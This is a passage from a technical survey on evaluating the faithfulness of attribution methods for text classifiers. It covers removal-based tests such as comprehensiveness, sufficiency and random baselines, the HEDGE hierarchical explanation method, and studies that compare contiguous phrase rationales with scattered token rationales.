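where $f(\varnothing)$ is the output for an empty text. In their illustration, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" has a 0.78 probability of being positive, which falls to 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain and to 0.50 with no text at all. Retention is then 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. They repeat the calculation for 50 random sets with the same number of tokens. If the attribution beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. A random ranking would win about half the time.

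The test also gives a p-value, calculated by adding one to the number of random sets that do at least as well and dividing the sum by 51. Beating 46 of 50 random sets on one text, a win rate of 92%, gives a p-value of 5/51, or about 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The published win rates are averages over up to 500 texts per dataset.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks and on sentiment in six other languages. They scored tokens in two ways, by attention weights and by gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each token. They also removed tokens in two ways, by deleting them and by filling the gaps with runs of words from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that indicate a label. The table gives some of the win rates for attention.

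| Model and task | Deletion | Words from other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B), sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Mistral (7B), news topics | 51.7% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), long film reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek (7B), long film reviews | 84.6% | 80.5% |

The first row shows the largest gap in the study, 44 percentage points. Gradients hardly changed for the same model and task, scoring 83.7% under deletion and 83.4% under replacement. Attention therefore looked slightly more faithful than gradients under one operator and worse than chance under the other. The choice of operator could also reverse a comparison of phrases with tokens.

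Such a large gap is unusual. Across the 21 combinations of model and task with shorter texts, the median gap for attention was 1.7 points in favour of deletion and the mean was 4.6. Without the Llama 3.2 case, the mean would be 2.7. On long reviews, the gap was in favour of replacement for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting four-fifths of a long review damages it badly, while replacement at least preserves its length. But only one of the four English datasets had long texts, so the reversal might be due to some other feature of that dataset.

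Basu and Chakraborty say that the random baseline cancels the effects of broken text. Their own results suggest that it does so only partly, because win rates still depend on the operator even though each attribution is compared with random sets under the same operator. The baseline is still useful because it shows when attributions are worse than random, which raw comprehensiveness or sufficiency would not reveal. Under deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, English task and attribution method had win rates below 50%, most of them for gradients. For the text containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive", Llama 3.1's gradients gave the highest score to "a".

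The amount of text kept can also change which method scores higher. For GPT-2 on German texts, gradients scored higher than attention when the top 10% of tokens were kept (54.5% against 47.2%), but attention scored much higher when 50% were kept (66.6% against 42.0%). Selecting whole phrases often means keeping more text than selecting single tokens, so phrase and token rankings need to be compared with the same amount of text kept, and at more than one such amount.

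The study also tested BERT itself, with 100 random sets per text. On film-review sentences, LIME did significantly better than random on 11.4% of texts, and the other three methods did so on none. On long reviews, the figures were 57.4% for gradients, 33.2% for attention and zero for the other two. On three further tasks, they were zero for every method. These zeros may understate the methods' success. The smallest p-value that 100 random sets can give is 1/101, and Basu and Chakraborty describe a correction for testing many texts at once. If they applied it to a whole dataset of 500 texts, either at least 50 would pass or none would. With more random sets, the test could detect a smaller number of passing texts.

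### Filling the gaps with fluent text

Mask tokens worked well for BERT but fail badly on models that predict the next word. In a small test by Basu and Chakraborty, the win rate for attention in GPT-2 was 59.8% with deletion and 12.9% with a placeholder for unknown words. BERT learned to fill in masked words during pretraining, whereas GPT-2 never saw a placeholder. Most larger language models share GPT-2's design, so researchers working on them have looked for replacements that read like ordinary text.

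Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, used a second language model as an editor. They trained it on texts with 5% to 50% of the tokens masked, each paired with its label and original wording, so it learned to fill gaps to suit a given label. In the test, they masked the top 10% of tokens and used the editor to fill the gaps to suit the runner-up class. If the classifier's prediction didn't flip, they masked 20%, and so on up to 50%. An attribution scores well if changing a small share of the text flips the prediction, so this is a version of the flip fraction.

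They tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters: one trained further on the task, and a general-purpose one that follows instructions. They used the model's own probability for each altered text to measure how strange it was, and counted a text as out-of-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of 200 original texts. The table shows the share of altered film-review sentences that were out-of-distribution, averaged over five levels of replacement. Each range covers three attribution methods.

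| Removal operator | Model trained on the task | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Editor, 1.4B parameters | 0.7–1.3% | 1.4–1.7% |
| Editor, 2.8B parameters | 0.4–0.9% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Editor, 6B parameters | 0.7–2.0% | 6.4–10.9% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Blocked attention | 0.0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Mask token | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |

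For the general-purpose model, the usual operators produced strange text most of the time, and the editors rarely did. The attribution methods that ranked highest were much the same whichever editor was used, but they varied among the usual operators. For the model trained on the task, all operators gave similar rankings.

The near-zero rates in the middle column are weaker evidence than they seem. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute them to training on a task, which makes a model lose some of the general language information it needs to detect odd text. A model that no longer detects that a text is odd may still classify it erratically. Hase and colleagues found that the choice of operator changed the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that had also been trained on their tasks.

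The range for deletion matters most for comparing phrases with tokens. When gradients chose the tokens, 19.9% of the shortened texts were out-of-distribution for the general-purpose model, compared with 81.4% when KernelSHAP chose them. The operator and the amounts of text removed were the same, so the damage depended on which tokens were removed. Removing equal numbers of tokens therefore does not guarantee equal damage, and removing phrases may well do a different amount of damage from removing individual tokens. The experiment did not compare unbroken runs with scattered tokens, so it is unclear which would do more damage.

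When an editor fluently replaces words to produce a text of the other class, it adds new evidence as well as removing the old. A flip shows that words in those positions can change the prediction, which is not quite the same as showing that the original words were responsible for the original prediction. This may favour phrases, because an editor can write "is a complete disaster" in four consecutive blanks but has much less freedom with four blanks spread over a sentence. Using words from other texts as replacements raises a milder form of the same concern, since a long run of them is more likely to contain a whole opinion.

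### Why scores do not carry over between classifiers

If classifiers react differently to text with words removed, a difference in their faithfulness scores may have little to do with their attributions. Crothers and colleagues examined this by applying the same attribution method, integrated gradients, to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for four tasks. They measured faithfulness as one minus the average flip fraction, so higher is better. On one task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia, the two classifiers were about equally accurate, with scores of 90.3 and 90.7 out of 100, but BERT scored 30.4% for faithfulness and RoBERTa only 11.8%. The main reason was that RoBERTa's prediction never flipped for 86% of texts, however many words were masked, compared with 9% for BERT.

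RoBERTa's low score may even reflect correct predictions. About 91% of the comments were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment will almost never make it toxic, so a classifier that keeps predicting "harmless" is right. Crothers and colleagues compare masking with an adversarial attack, a small change to the input that alters the prediction but not the correct answer. In a news story about a recall vote in Venezuela, changing "vote" to "election" moved BERT's prediction from world news to business news, and so did masking "vote". A study that uses label flips to compare phrases with tokens should therefore report each class separately. Otherwise its result may depend mostly on the class whose predictions change easily when words are removed.

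Crothers and colleagues also averaged the token vectors from the second-to-last layer into one vector per text, and tracked how far these vectors moved as masking increased. Masking two tokens moved them well away from those of the original texts in the film-review samples, which averaged 12 tokens, but made little difference in the toxicity samples, which averaged 97. On the toxicity task, RoBERTa's vectors also moved less than BERT's, which might explain why RoBERTa's predictions changed so rarely. The researchers infer that predictions become erratic because the vectors leave the familiar region, but they measured only that the two occur together.

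They conclude that removal tests are meaningful for comparing explanations of one classifier but not for comparing classifiers. The normalised AOPC of Edin and colleagues partly fixes this, but finding the lowest and highest possible scores takes a lot of computation, and they call for faster measures. It also doesn't answer the objection about broken text, because both limits come from running the classifier on the same kind of shortened texts. If a strange fragment sends the probability to zero, it raises the upper limit as well.

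### Removing part of every token

All the tests so far remove a token completely or leave it intact. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, instead remove part of every token, in proportion to its score. If $x_i$ is the vector for token $i$ and $a_i$ its score between 0 and 1, the classifier receives

$$x'_i = x_i \odot e_i,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and each entry of $e_i$ is 1 with probability $q_i$ and 0 otherwise. For sufficiency $q_i = a_i$, so a token with a score of 0.9 keeps about 90% of its numbers. For comprehensiveness $q_i = 1 - a_i$, and the same token keeps about 10%. No cut-off is necessary, and the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order.

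Zhao and Aletras judged the new measures by how often they scored a real attribution above a random one for the same text. On BERT-sized classifiers, soft comprehensiveness did so 52.9% of the time and ordinary comprehensiveness 39.4%, while soft sufficiency did so 46.2% of the time and ordinary sufficiency 34.9%. Soft removal did better in most comparisons, but 52.9% is barely above chance. The figures below half may partly reflect ties, which count as failures. Many of the attributions may also have been no better than random, and the experiment cannot distinguish a poor measure from poor attributions.

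Zhao and Aletras argue that soft removal keeps inputs closer to normal because no token disappears entirely, but they did not measure this directly. During training, a classifier may never have received a vector with a random half of its numbers set to zero, either.

A later version keeps or blanks each token's whole vector at random. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, January 2026) corrected this version. On long film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, gradient-based scores about 20, and a method called Value Zeroing 8. Random scores came second of eight methods on soft sufficiency simply because they kept more of the review.

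To equalise the amounts, Huang and Chan choose the power $\alpha$ for each text of $m$ tokens so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $\pi$ is the share of the text that every method should keep. Scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 have an average of 0.5, for example, and squaring them lowers it to 0.325. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and average the results. Random scores then came last of nine methods on sufficiency for the same reviews, with both Llama and Mistral. But on comprehensiveness for short review sentences, random scores came second for one model and first for the other. Keeping equal amounts of text removed one bias without making the test reliable.

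Phrase scores would be especially prone to this bias. If a phrase-level attribution gives "not bad" a score of 0.9, each token has a 0.9 probability of staying in the text, so 1.8 tokens stay on average. With token-level scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 1.1. The correction would equalise these totals, but soft removal draws each token separately, so it can keep "bad" and remove "not". To test a phrase as a unit, an experimenter would have to make one draw for the whole phrase.

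### A random control for phrases

Suppose we remove five words from "The plot is not bad but the acting is awful". Removing "but the acting is awful" leaves a normal sentence, while removing "plot", "not", "bad", "acting" and "awful" leaves "The is but the is". The second text is less grammatical, but it has also lost every word that describes the film, while the first still expresses an opinion. If removing the scattered words lowers the classifier's score more, either difference could be the cause.

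If damage to a text tends by itself to lower the probability, it should bias the two standard measures in opposite directions. Removing scattered tokens would inflate their comprehensiveness and make phrases look worse by comparison. Sufficiency would favour phrases, because a clause kept whole is readable and five scattered words are not. This is an inference from the experiments above, none of which compared scattered and contiguous removals of the same length. However, the fragment about beautiful images shows that further damage can raise the probability.

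Each removal therefore needs random controls with the same number of tokens and the same pattern of gaps. For a four-token phrase, the controls are other runs of four consecutive tokens from the same text. If removing the top-ranked tokens leaves one gap of two tokens and two gaps of one, the controls are random sets that leave the same pattern. The random sets in *ICE* match only the number of tokens, which is enough for comparing two token rankings but not for judging a phrase.

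In an invented example, removing a phrase lowers the probability by 0.60, and removing the same number of top-ranked tokens lowers it by 0.65. Removing random scattered tokens lowers it by 0.40 on average, and removing a random run of consecutive tokens lowers it by 0.25. If scattered tokens are the control for both, the top-ranked tokens score higher than the phrase, at 0.25 above random compared with 0.20. If random runs are the control for the phrase, it scores 0.35 above random, which is higher than the tokens. Subtracting the control assumes that the effects of damaging the text and losing its content add up, which may not hold when words interact, so evaluations should report both raw drops alongside the differences.

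Short texts have few runs of words that can serve as controls. In a ten-word sentence, a four-word phrase under test is one of only seven possible runs, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/7, or about 0.14. Experimenters therefore have to pool many texts to test for significance. Controls can also overlap with the phrase under test. If the phrase is "the acting is awful", three of the other six runs share words with it. Random runs also tend to cut across grammatical boundaries, as "bad but the acting" does, so removing them leaves less grammatical text than removing a complete clause. Using only complete phrases of the same length as controls would avoid this, but many sentences have no second phrase of the right length.

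## Splitting a text into ever smaller spans with HEDGE

The first methods that scored phrases inside neural classifiers predate most of this debate about fair removal tests. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers mainly worked on choosing which phrases to show, because a text contains too many to show them all. A sentence of 20 words has 210 unbroken runs of words, counting single words and the sentence itself. Researchers addressed this with a hierarchy, a tree with the single words at the bottom, the whole text at the top and a selection of phrases in between, each with its own score. HEDGE, which Chen and colleagues published in 2020, is the most relevant here because they ran removal tests on BERT.

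### Building phrases up from single words

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, introduced agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which builds the tree from the bottom up. To score a phrase, ACD splits the numbers in every layer of the network into two parts that add up to the original, one due to the phrase and one due to everything else. The phrase's part of the output is its score. ACD starts with the highest-scored words, extends each by one neighbouring word, and prioritises the extensions that raise the score most. In one film-review sentence, it found a positive phrase, "a great ensemble cast", and a negative one, "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary". The classifier, an LSTM (a common type of recurrent network), wrongly rated the sentence positive, and in the tree, the error appeared where the two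 phrases join. Singh and colleagues ran no removal test, but they tested these text explanations on eleven graduate students. The students were better at picking the more accurate of two LSTMs with ACD than with integrated gradients or leave-one-out, but not significantly better than with the older decomposition scores, which have no tree.

Jin, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, objected that ACD's score for a phrase depends on the words around it, because the calculation mixes the two parts at each layer. The score of "interesting" in "not interesting" may then already include some effect of "not", so comparing the phrase with its two words does not isolate the effect of joining them. Their remedy is to average the phrase's effect over many different surroundings:

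$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[s(x^{(k)}) - s(x^{(k)} \setminus p)\bigr].$$

Here $s$ is the classifier's raw output for a class, and $x^{(k)}$ is the text after a language model has replaced the words next to the phrase $p$. Jin and colleagues replaced ten words and drew $K = 20$ samples. This version, called sampling and occlusion (SOC), needs only the classifier's outputs, while a second version (SCD) does the averaging inside the network's layers. On BERT, SOC's phrase scores correlated at 0.66 with people's sentiment ratings of the same phrases, compared with 0.41 for removing the phrase and 0.37 for ACD. But agreement with human ratings measures plausibility more than faithfulness, and Jin and colleagues ran no removal test either.

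### How HEDGE chooses where to cut

HEDGE, short for "Hierarchical Explanation via Divisive Generation", works from the top down. It starts with the whole text as one span, Chen and colleagues' term for an unbroken run of words. It cuts the text where the two sides interact least and scores both pieces. Then it considers every possible cut in all the remaining spans, makes the one with the weakest interaction, and repeats this until only single words are left. A text of $n$ words needs $n-1$ cuts, so HEDGE scores $2(n-1)$ spans, or 38 of the 210 possible spans in a 20-word sentence. If an early cut divides a phrase, no later span can contain the whole phrase.

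To measure the interaction between two neighbouring spans $a$ and $b$, HEDGE uses the Shapley interaction index, which extends Shapley values from single players to pairs. Let $f(S)$ be the probability of the originally predicted class when padding tokens replace every word outside the set of spans $S$. The joint effect of $a$ and $b$, beyond the sum of their separate effects, is

$$\Delta(a,b,S) = f(S \cup \{a,b\}) - f(S \cup \{a\}) - f(S \cup \{b\}) + f(S).$$

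This effect can change with the other spans present, so the index is a weighted average over them:

$$\phi(a,b) = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{N} \setminus \{a,b\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\Delta(a,b,S),$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ contains $a$, $b$ and their neighbours, $M$ is the number of spans in $\mathcal{N}$, and the weights add up to 1. If $\mathcal{N}$ included every span in the text, the number of runs would grow exponentially. Chen and colleagues assume that words interact mostly with what stands next to them, and include only two neighbouring spans.

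After each cut, HEDGE gives the classifier each new span $s$ by itself and calculates

$$\psi(s) = f_{\hat y}(s) - \max_{y' \neq \hat y} f_{y'}(s),$$

the probability of the originally predicted class $\hat y$ minus that of its strongest rival. With two classes this is $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of the original class.

In an example with invented probabilities, the classifier rates the sentence "this was not bad" 0.96 positive and a text of padding tokens 0.30. The first cut can fall in three places. There are no other spans yet, so the index is $\Delta$ with $S$ empty.

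| First cut | Whole − left − right + empty | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| this / was not bad | 0.96 − 0.32 − 0.90 + 0.30 | 0.04 |
| this was / not bad | 0.96 − 0.30 − 0.95 + 0.30 | 0.01 |
| this was not / bad | 0.96 − 0.27 − 0.04 + 0.30 | 0.95 |

HEDGE cuts between "was" and "not". The new span "this was" scores 2 × 0.30 − 1 = −0.40, and "not bad" scores 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90.

The second cut can divide either span, and each now has the other as a neighbour, so the index averages the values of $\Delta$ with the neighbour absent and present. Suppose "not" alone has a probability of 0.25 and "this was bad" has 0.03. For "not" and "bad", the joint effect is 0.95 − 0.25 − 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.96 with "this was" absent, and 0.96 − 0.27 − 0.03 + 0.30 = 0.96 with it present. If the index for "this" and "was" is 0.03, HEDGE separates those two next and leaves "not bad" whole until the last cut. "Not bad"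 has the highest score of all the spans in the tree, so it would be the phrase-level explanation.

Chen and colleagues also tried merging spans from the bottom up with the same index, but this worked worse. For "a waste of good performance", which an LSTM classified as negative, merging did not join "waste" and "good" until the top of the tree. Splitting from the top down kept "waste of good" as a separate span. They suggest that the index is least accurate at the bottom, where there are many small spans, and that early mistakes then affect every later merge.

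The formula selects the lowest value of the index, which is not always the value closest to zero. Redundant phrases have a negative interaction. If the probability of the negative class is 0.90 with either "awful acting" or "terrible plot" alone, 0.98 with both and 0.50 with neither, the interaction is 0.98 − 0.90 − 0.90 + 0.50 = −0.32. HEDGE would separate the two phrases early and give each a score of 0.80, while leave-one-out would give each only 0.08.

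A drawback of $\psi$ is that it compares the predicted class with a rival class without correcting for the classifier's output on empty text. In the example, "this was" scores −0.40 even though the classifier gives it the same 0.30 as padding, so the negative score comes entirely from the classifier's bias on empty input.

### Which level the removal tests scored

Chen and colleagues tested HEDGE on an LSTM, a convolutional network (CNN) and BERT. They trained each model on two datasets of film reviews, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains single sentences, and IMDB, which contains long reviews. For IMDB, they explained a sample of 2,000 reviews. BERT was the most accurate on both datasets, with 92.4% on SST and 93.0% on IMDB.

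They deleted the 20% of words with the highest scores and averaged the drop in probability. They call this AOPC, although it uses one cut-off instead of averaging over several. For a second measure, which they call log-odds, they replaced the same share of words with padding tokens and averaged $\log(p_{\text{after}}/p_{\text{before}})$, so lower is better. A fall from 0.90 to 0.45 gives −0.69. The table shows their results for BERT. SampleShapley estimates Shapley values from random samples, and L-Shapley and C-Shapley are faster approximations based on nearby words.

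| Method | SST, AOPC | SST, log-odds | IMDB, AOPC | IMDB, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.479 | −0.862 | 0.411 | −1.126 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.464 | −0.723 | 0.335 | −0.849 |
| SampleShapley | 0.462 | −0.836 | 0.355 | −1.037 |
| L-Shapley | 0.435 | −0.809 | 0.347 | −1.024 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.411 | −0.765 | 0.223 | −0.917 |
| C-Shapley | 0.410 | −0.754 | 0.331 | −0.973 |
| LIME | 0.134 | −0.186 | 0.060 | −0.133 |

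HEDGE came first on both measures, on the LSTM and the CNN as well. But Chen and colleagues removed only single words in these tests. They ranked the words at the bottom of the tree by $\psi$ and removed them in that order, without using any phrases from higher levels. The result shows that HEDGE ranked words better than its rivals did, but not that phrase attributions can be as faithful as token attributions.

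The tree cannot have affected these figures, because its bottom level always consists of the same single words and the formula for $\psi$ scores each of them alone. HEDGE would have had the same AOPC if it had split every text at random. The experiment therefore tested a very simple attribution method that shows the classifier one word at a time.

In the example sentence, if "was" alone has a probability of 0.26, the word scores are −0.36 for "this", −0.48 for "was", −0.50 for "not" and −0.92 for "bad". A removal test on the bottom level would ignore the phrase that HEDGE correctly identified and delete "this", the highest-scoring word, first. That would lower the probability from 0.96 to 0.90, while deleting "not" would lower it to 0.03.

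HEDGE's single-word scores beat leave-one-out by only 0.015 on SST, but on IMDB they beat SampleShapley by 0.056 and leave-one-out by 0.076. The larger gap on IMDB might be because long reviews contain more redundant evidence, which leave-one-out underrates, but Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. They report that leave-one-out did better than HEDGE when they removed a smaller share of the words, and suspect this is because leave-one-out selects words by the test's own criterion.

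LIME's scores for BERT look too low. Chen and colleagues conclude that LIME is "not fully capable" of explaining such a deep network, but LIME did well on similar classifiers in tests by DeYoung and colleagues and by Zhou and Shah. LIME's results depend on how many texts it samples, so a poorly chosen sample size is a more likely cause than the network's depth. HEDGE's lead over LIME on BERT is therefore weak evidence that HEDGE is better, although its lead over the Shapley methods does not depend on LIME's scores.

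### A score for isolated fragments

Jin and colleagues had already tested a score much like $\psi$, called Direct Feed, which takes the classifier's output on a word or phrase alone as its importance. For BERT on film-review sentences, Direct Feed's word scores had a correlation of only 0.20 with the weights of a simple linear model trained to judge sentiment from single words, compared with 0.63 for SOC. This need not contradict HEDGE's success on the removal tests, because the two results measure different things. The linear model's weights show which words express sentiment in general, but BERT may have relied on other words in a particular review.

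In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on ordinary sentences and also on isolated words with reversed labels, so that "awful" alone was labeled positive. The network was as accurate on whole sentences as before, but Direct Feed's correlation fell from 0.68 to −0.38 for words and from 0.56 to 0.09 for phrases. SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60 for words and 0.55 for phrases. The training was artificial, but the experiment shows that a classifier's output for a fragment may not reflect how it uses the same words in a sentence. HEDGE's span scores have this weakness too, and it presumably matters most for short spans, which look least like the training texts.

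### What the cohesion score adds

Only one of Chen and colleagues' automatic measures tests a phrase from the tree. The cohesion score takes the highest-scored span, removes its words from the text and puts them back one at a time at random positions. For "a waste of good performance", the result might be "good a performance of waste". The score is the average fall in the probability of the predicted class over 100 such shuffles:

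$$\text{cohesion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{100}\sum_{q=1}^{100}\bigl[f(x_i) - f(\bar x_i^{(q)})\bigr],$$

where $\bar x_i^{(q)}$ is the $q$-th shuffled version of text $i$ and $N$ is the number of texts.

| Method and classifier | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| HEDGE, BERT | 0.124 | 0.103 |
| HEDGE, CNN | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| HEDGE, LSTM | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| ACD, LSTM | 0.015 | 0.038 |

A removal test cannot distinguish a phrase that matters as a phrase from one that only contains strong words. Shuffling keeps every word, so any fall in probability must come from the changed order. BERT's fall of 0.124 on SST is therefore evidence that word order affects its predictions. Chen and colleagues give a supporting example, a positive review containing "not a bad". HEDGE's first cut for BERT kept those three words together, and BERT classified the review correctly. The LSTM did not capture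 the interaction between "not" and "bad" and classified the review as negative.

The cohesion score does not measure how much the prediction depends on the phrase, because the phrase's words are all still in the text. Moving any run of words around makes a sentence less normal, but Chen and colleagues did not shuffle other random runs of the same length as a control. They conclude from BERT's higher scores that it combines words within important phrases more than the LSTM does, but the scores might just mean that BERT is more sensitive to disordered text.

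Length also complicates the comparison between HEDGE and ACD, because a longer span has more words to scatter and the score doesn't correct for this. Chen and colleagues mention that both methods can select very long spans, and they limited spans to five words for a test with people. In that test, nine crowd workers saw 100 long reviews alongside each method's top-scored word or phrase, which they used to guess the LSTM's prediction. Their guesses matched the prediction for 89% of the reviews with HEDGE, 85% with LIME and 68% with ACD. HEDGE's lead over LIME may be partly due to length, since a phrase of up to five words gives a reader more information than a single word.

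### Later scores for groups of words

Integrated Directional Gradients (IDG), which Sikdar and colleagues introduced in 2021, scores groups of words without removing any. It follows the same path as integrated gradients but measures how the output changes when all the words in a group move together. The experimenter chooses the meaningful groups in advance, usually from the sentence's grammar, whereas HEDGE finds its spans from the classifier's behaviour. IDG also requires access to the network's internals, while HEDGE needs only its outputs.

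IDG's scores also satisfy a set of mathematical rules that $\psi$ does not. Every score is zero or positive, and a group never scores less than a smaller group inside it. If two groups do not overlap, their union scores at least as much as the two added together:

$$v(S \cup T) \ge v(S) + v(T).$$

"Not bad" will therefore always score at least as much as "not" and "bad" combined, regardless of how the classifier uses them. A high IDG score for a phrase is not evidence that the classifier treats it as a unit, and ranking phrases and words together favors long phrases. HEDGE can use a negative score to mark a phrase as evidence against the predicted class, but IDG cannot mark such phrases.

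*Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients* (Ballestero Ribó, 2025) tested IDG on a BERT classifier for hate speech. For single words, IDG was less faithful than integrated gradients and SHAP but agreed best with the words that people had marked. Its phrase scores did well on two faithfulness metrics, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, adapted to phrases. Unlike the tests of HEDGE, this evaluates the phrases themselves, although comparing phrases with words would still require equal token budgets. The work is a master's thesis that covers one classifier and one dataset.

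HEDGE remained a standard baseline for new methods. *PE* (2024), which proposes a faster way to build the tree, used both HEDGE and SOC as baselines. In *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that requiring groups to be unbroken runs of words makes explanations easy to read but may lose interactions between distant words. In "The film is not, for all its famous names, any good", the important pair is "not" and "good". HEDGE can group them only in a span that includes the six words between them, and removing that span would use most of the token budget on words that may hardly matter. Ju and colleagues instead allow groups of words from anywhere in the text.

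## Contiguous phrases against scattered tokens of the same total length

HEDGE's removal tests deleted only single words, so they could not show what an explanation loses when its words must be adjacent. In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) compared scattered and contiguous rationales with the same number of tokens. A rationale is the part of a text offered as the explanation. A scattered rationale contains the $K$ highest-scored tokens wherever they occur, while a contiguous rationale is the run of $K$ adjacent tokens with the highest total score.

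### Two rationales from one set of scores

Both types start from the same token scores. Suppose an attribution gives these invented scores to a ten-token sentence:

| The | plot | is | not | bad | but | the | acting | is | awful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

With a budget of two tokens, the scattered rationale is "not" and "awful" (total score 0.50). The contiguous one is "not bad" (0.35), which narrowly beats "is awful" (0.34), so it leaves out "awful", the token with the highest score. With three tokens, the contiguous rationale changes to "acting is awful" (0.46), while the scattered one adds "bad".

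Chrysostomou and Aletras used four datasets. SST contains sentences from film reviews, averaging 18 words, and AG News contains news texts sorted into four topics, averaging 36 words. Evidence Inference contains abstracts of medical trials, averaging 363 words, and the task is to classify how a treatment affected an outcome. MultiRC texts average 305 words, and the task is to classify whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true. Selections were limited to 10% of the text for Evidence Inference and 20% for the others, which is about 4 words for SST, 7 for AG News, 36 for Evidence Inference and 61 for MultiRC. The classifiers were BERT, RoBERTa and SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific text, so the results apply to models of about that size.

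The token scores came from six methods, including attention weights, integrated gradients and LIME. To remove a rationale, the researchers replaced each of its tokens with a mask token. Removing a four-token phrase therefore leaves four masks, so, as argued earlier, the best tokens always do at least as well as the best phrase.

They rescaled comprehensiveness and sufficiency by the drop from the full text to a blank input, $d = f(x) - f(\varnothing)$:

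$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{\max(0,\, f(x) - f(x \setminus r))}{d}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{\max(0,\, f(x) - f(r))}{d}.$$

Higher is better for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If the probability is 0.95 for the full text, 0.50 for a blank text, 0.68 for the text without the rationale and 0.86 for the rationale alone, comprehensiveness is 0.27/0.45 = 0.60 and sufficiency is 1 − 0.09/0.45 = 0.80.

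### The cost of contiguity

The table compares contiguous phrases and scattered tokens at the fixed lengths, using the scoring method that did best for each type. Label agreement is the macro F1 score, which weights all classes equally, between the predictions before and after masking the rationale. It is 100 if no label changes, and lower values mean that masking had a larger effect.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, scattered | Comprehensiveness, contiguous | Sufficiency, scattered | Sufficiency, contiguous | Label agreement, scattered | Label agreement, contiguous |
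|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 63.3 | 70.9 |
| AG News | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 78.8 | 89.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 32.6 | 55.3 |
| MultiRC | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 67.3 | 69.0 |

Contiguity lowered comprehensiveness by 0.08 on SST (15% of the scattered score), 0.11 on AG News (39%) and 0.25 on Evidence Inference (31%). It raised comprehensiveness by 0.05 on MultiRC, although label agreement still slightly favoured scattered tokens. Contiguity had the opposite effect on sufficiency on every dataset. Contiguous rationales had a small advantage on SST and AG News and a very large one on Evidence Inference, where their sufficiency was about twice as high.

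We would expect roughly this pattern if scattered gaps damage a text more than one solid gap does, so the loss in comprehensiveness might be an artefact. *Variable Instance-Level Explainability for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021), a preprint of the same work, allows a partial check because it includes random rationales of both types. It reports macro F1 against the correct labels after masking, with four scoring methods instead of six. Lower values again mean a larger effect.

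| Dataset | Full text | Random scattered tokens | Best scattered rationale | Random run | Best contiguous rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 90.7 | 84.3 | 69.7 | 84.8 | 74.5 |
| AG News | 92.7 | 90.6 | 77.3 | 90.6 | 87.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 80.6 | 76.3 | 36.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| MultiRC | 75.9 | 60.0 | 36.8 | 46.0 | 43.3 |

On the first three datasets, masking a random run did about as much damage as masking the same number of random tokens. The shape of the gap therefore seems to explain little of why masking contiguous rationales does less damage than masking scattered ones there, at least when mask tokens fill the gaps. This control is imperfect because the top-scored tokens may form a different pattern of gaps from random ones. But on Evidence Inference, the best scattered rationale lowered F1 by 40 points more than random tokens did, while the best contiguous rationale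 lowered it by only 19 points more than a random run did.

The MultiRC results look quite different with this control. Masking a random contiguous span lowered F1 to 46.0, and masking the best contiguous rationale lowered it only 2.7 points further. Masking the best scattered rationale gave an F1 23.2 points lower than masking random tokens. The apparent success of contiguous rationales on MultiRC may therefore come mostly from the damage done by masking any long span. Even the scattered result is hard to interpret, because a two-class classifier that gives every text the same label has a macro F1 of at most 50. Scores of 37 to 46 might mean only that the classifier no longer distinguishes between the texts.

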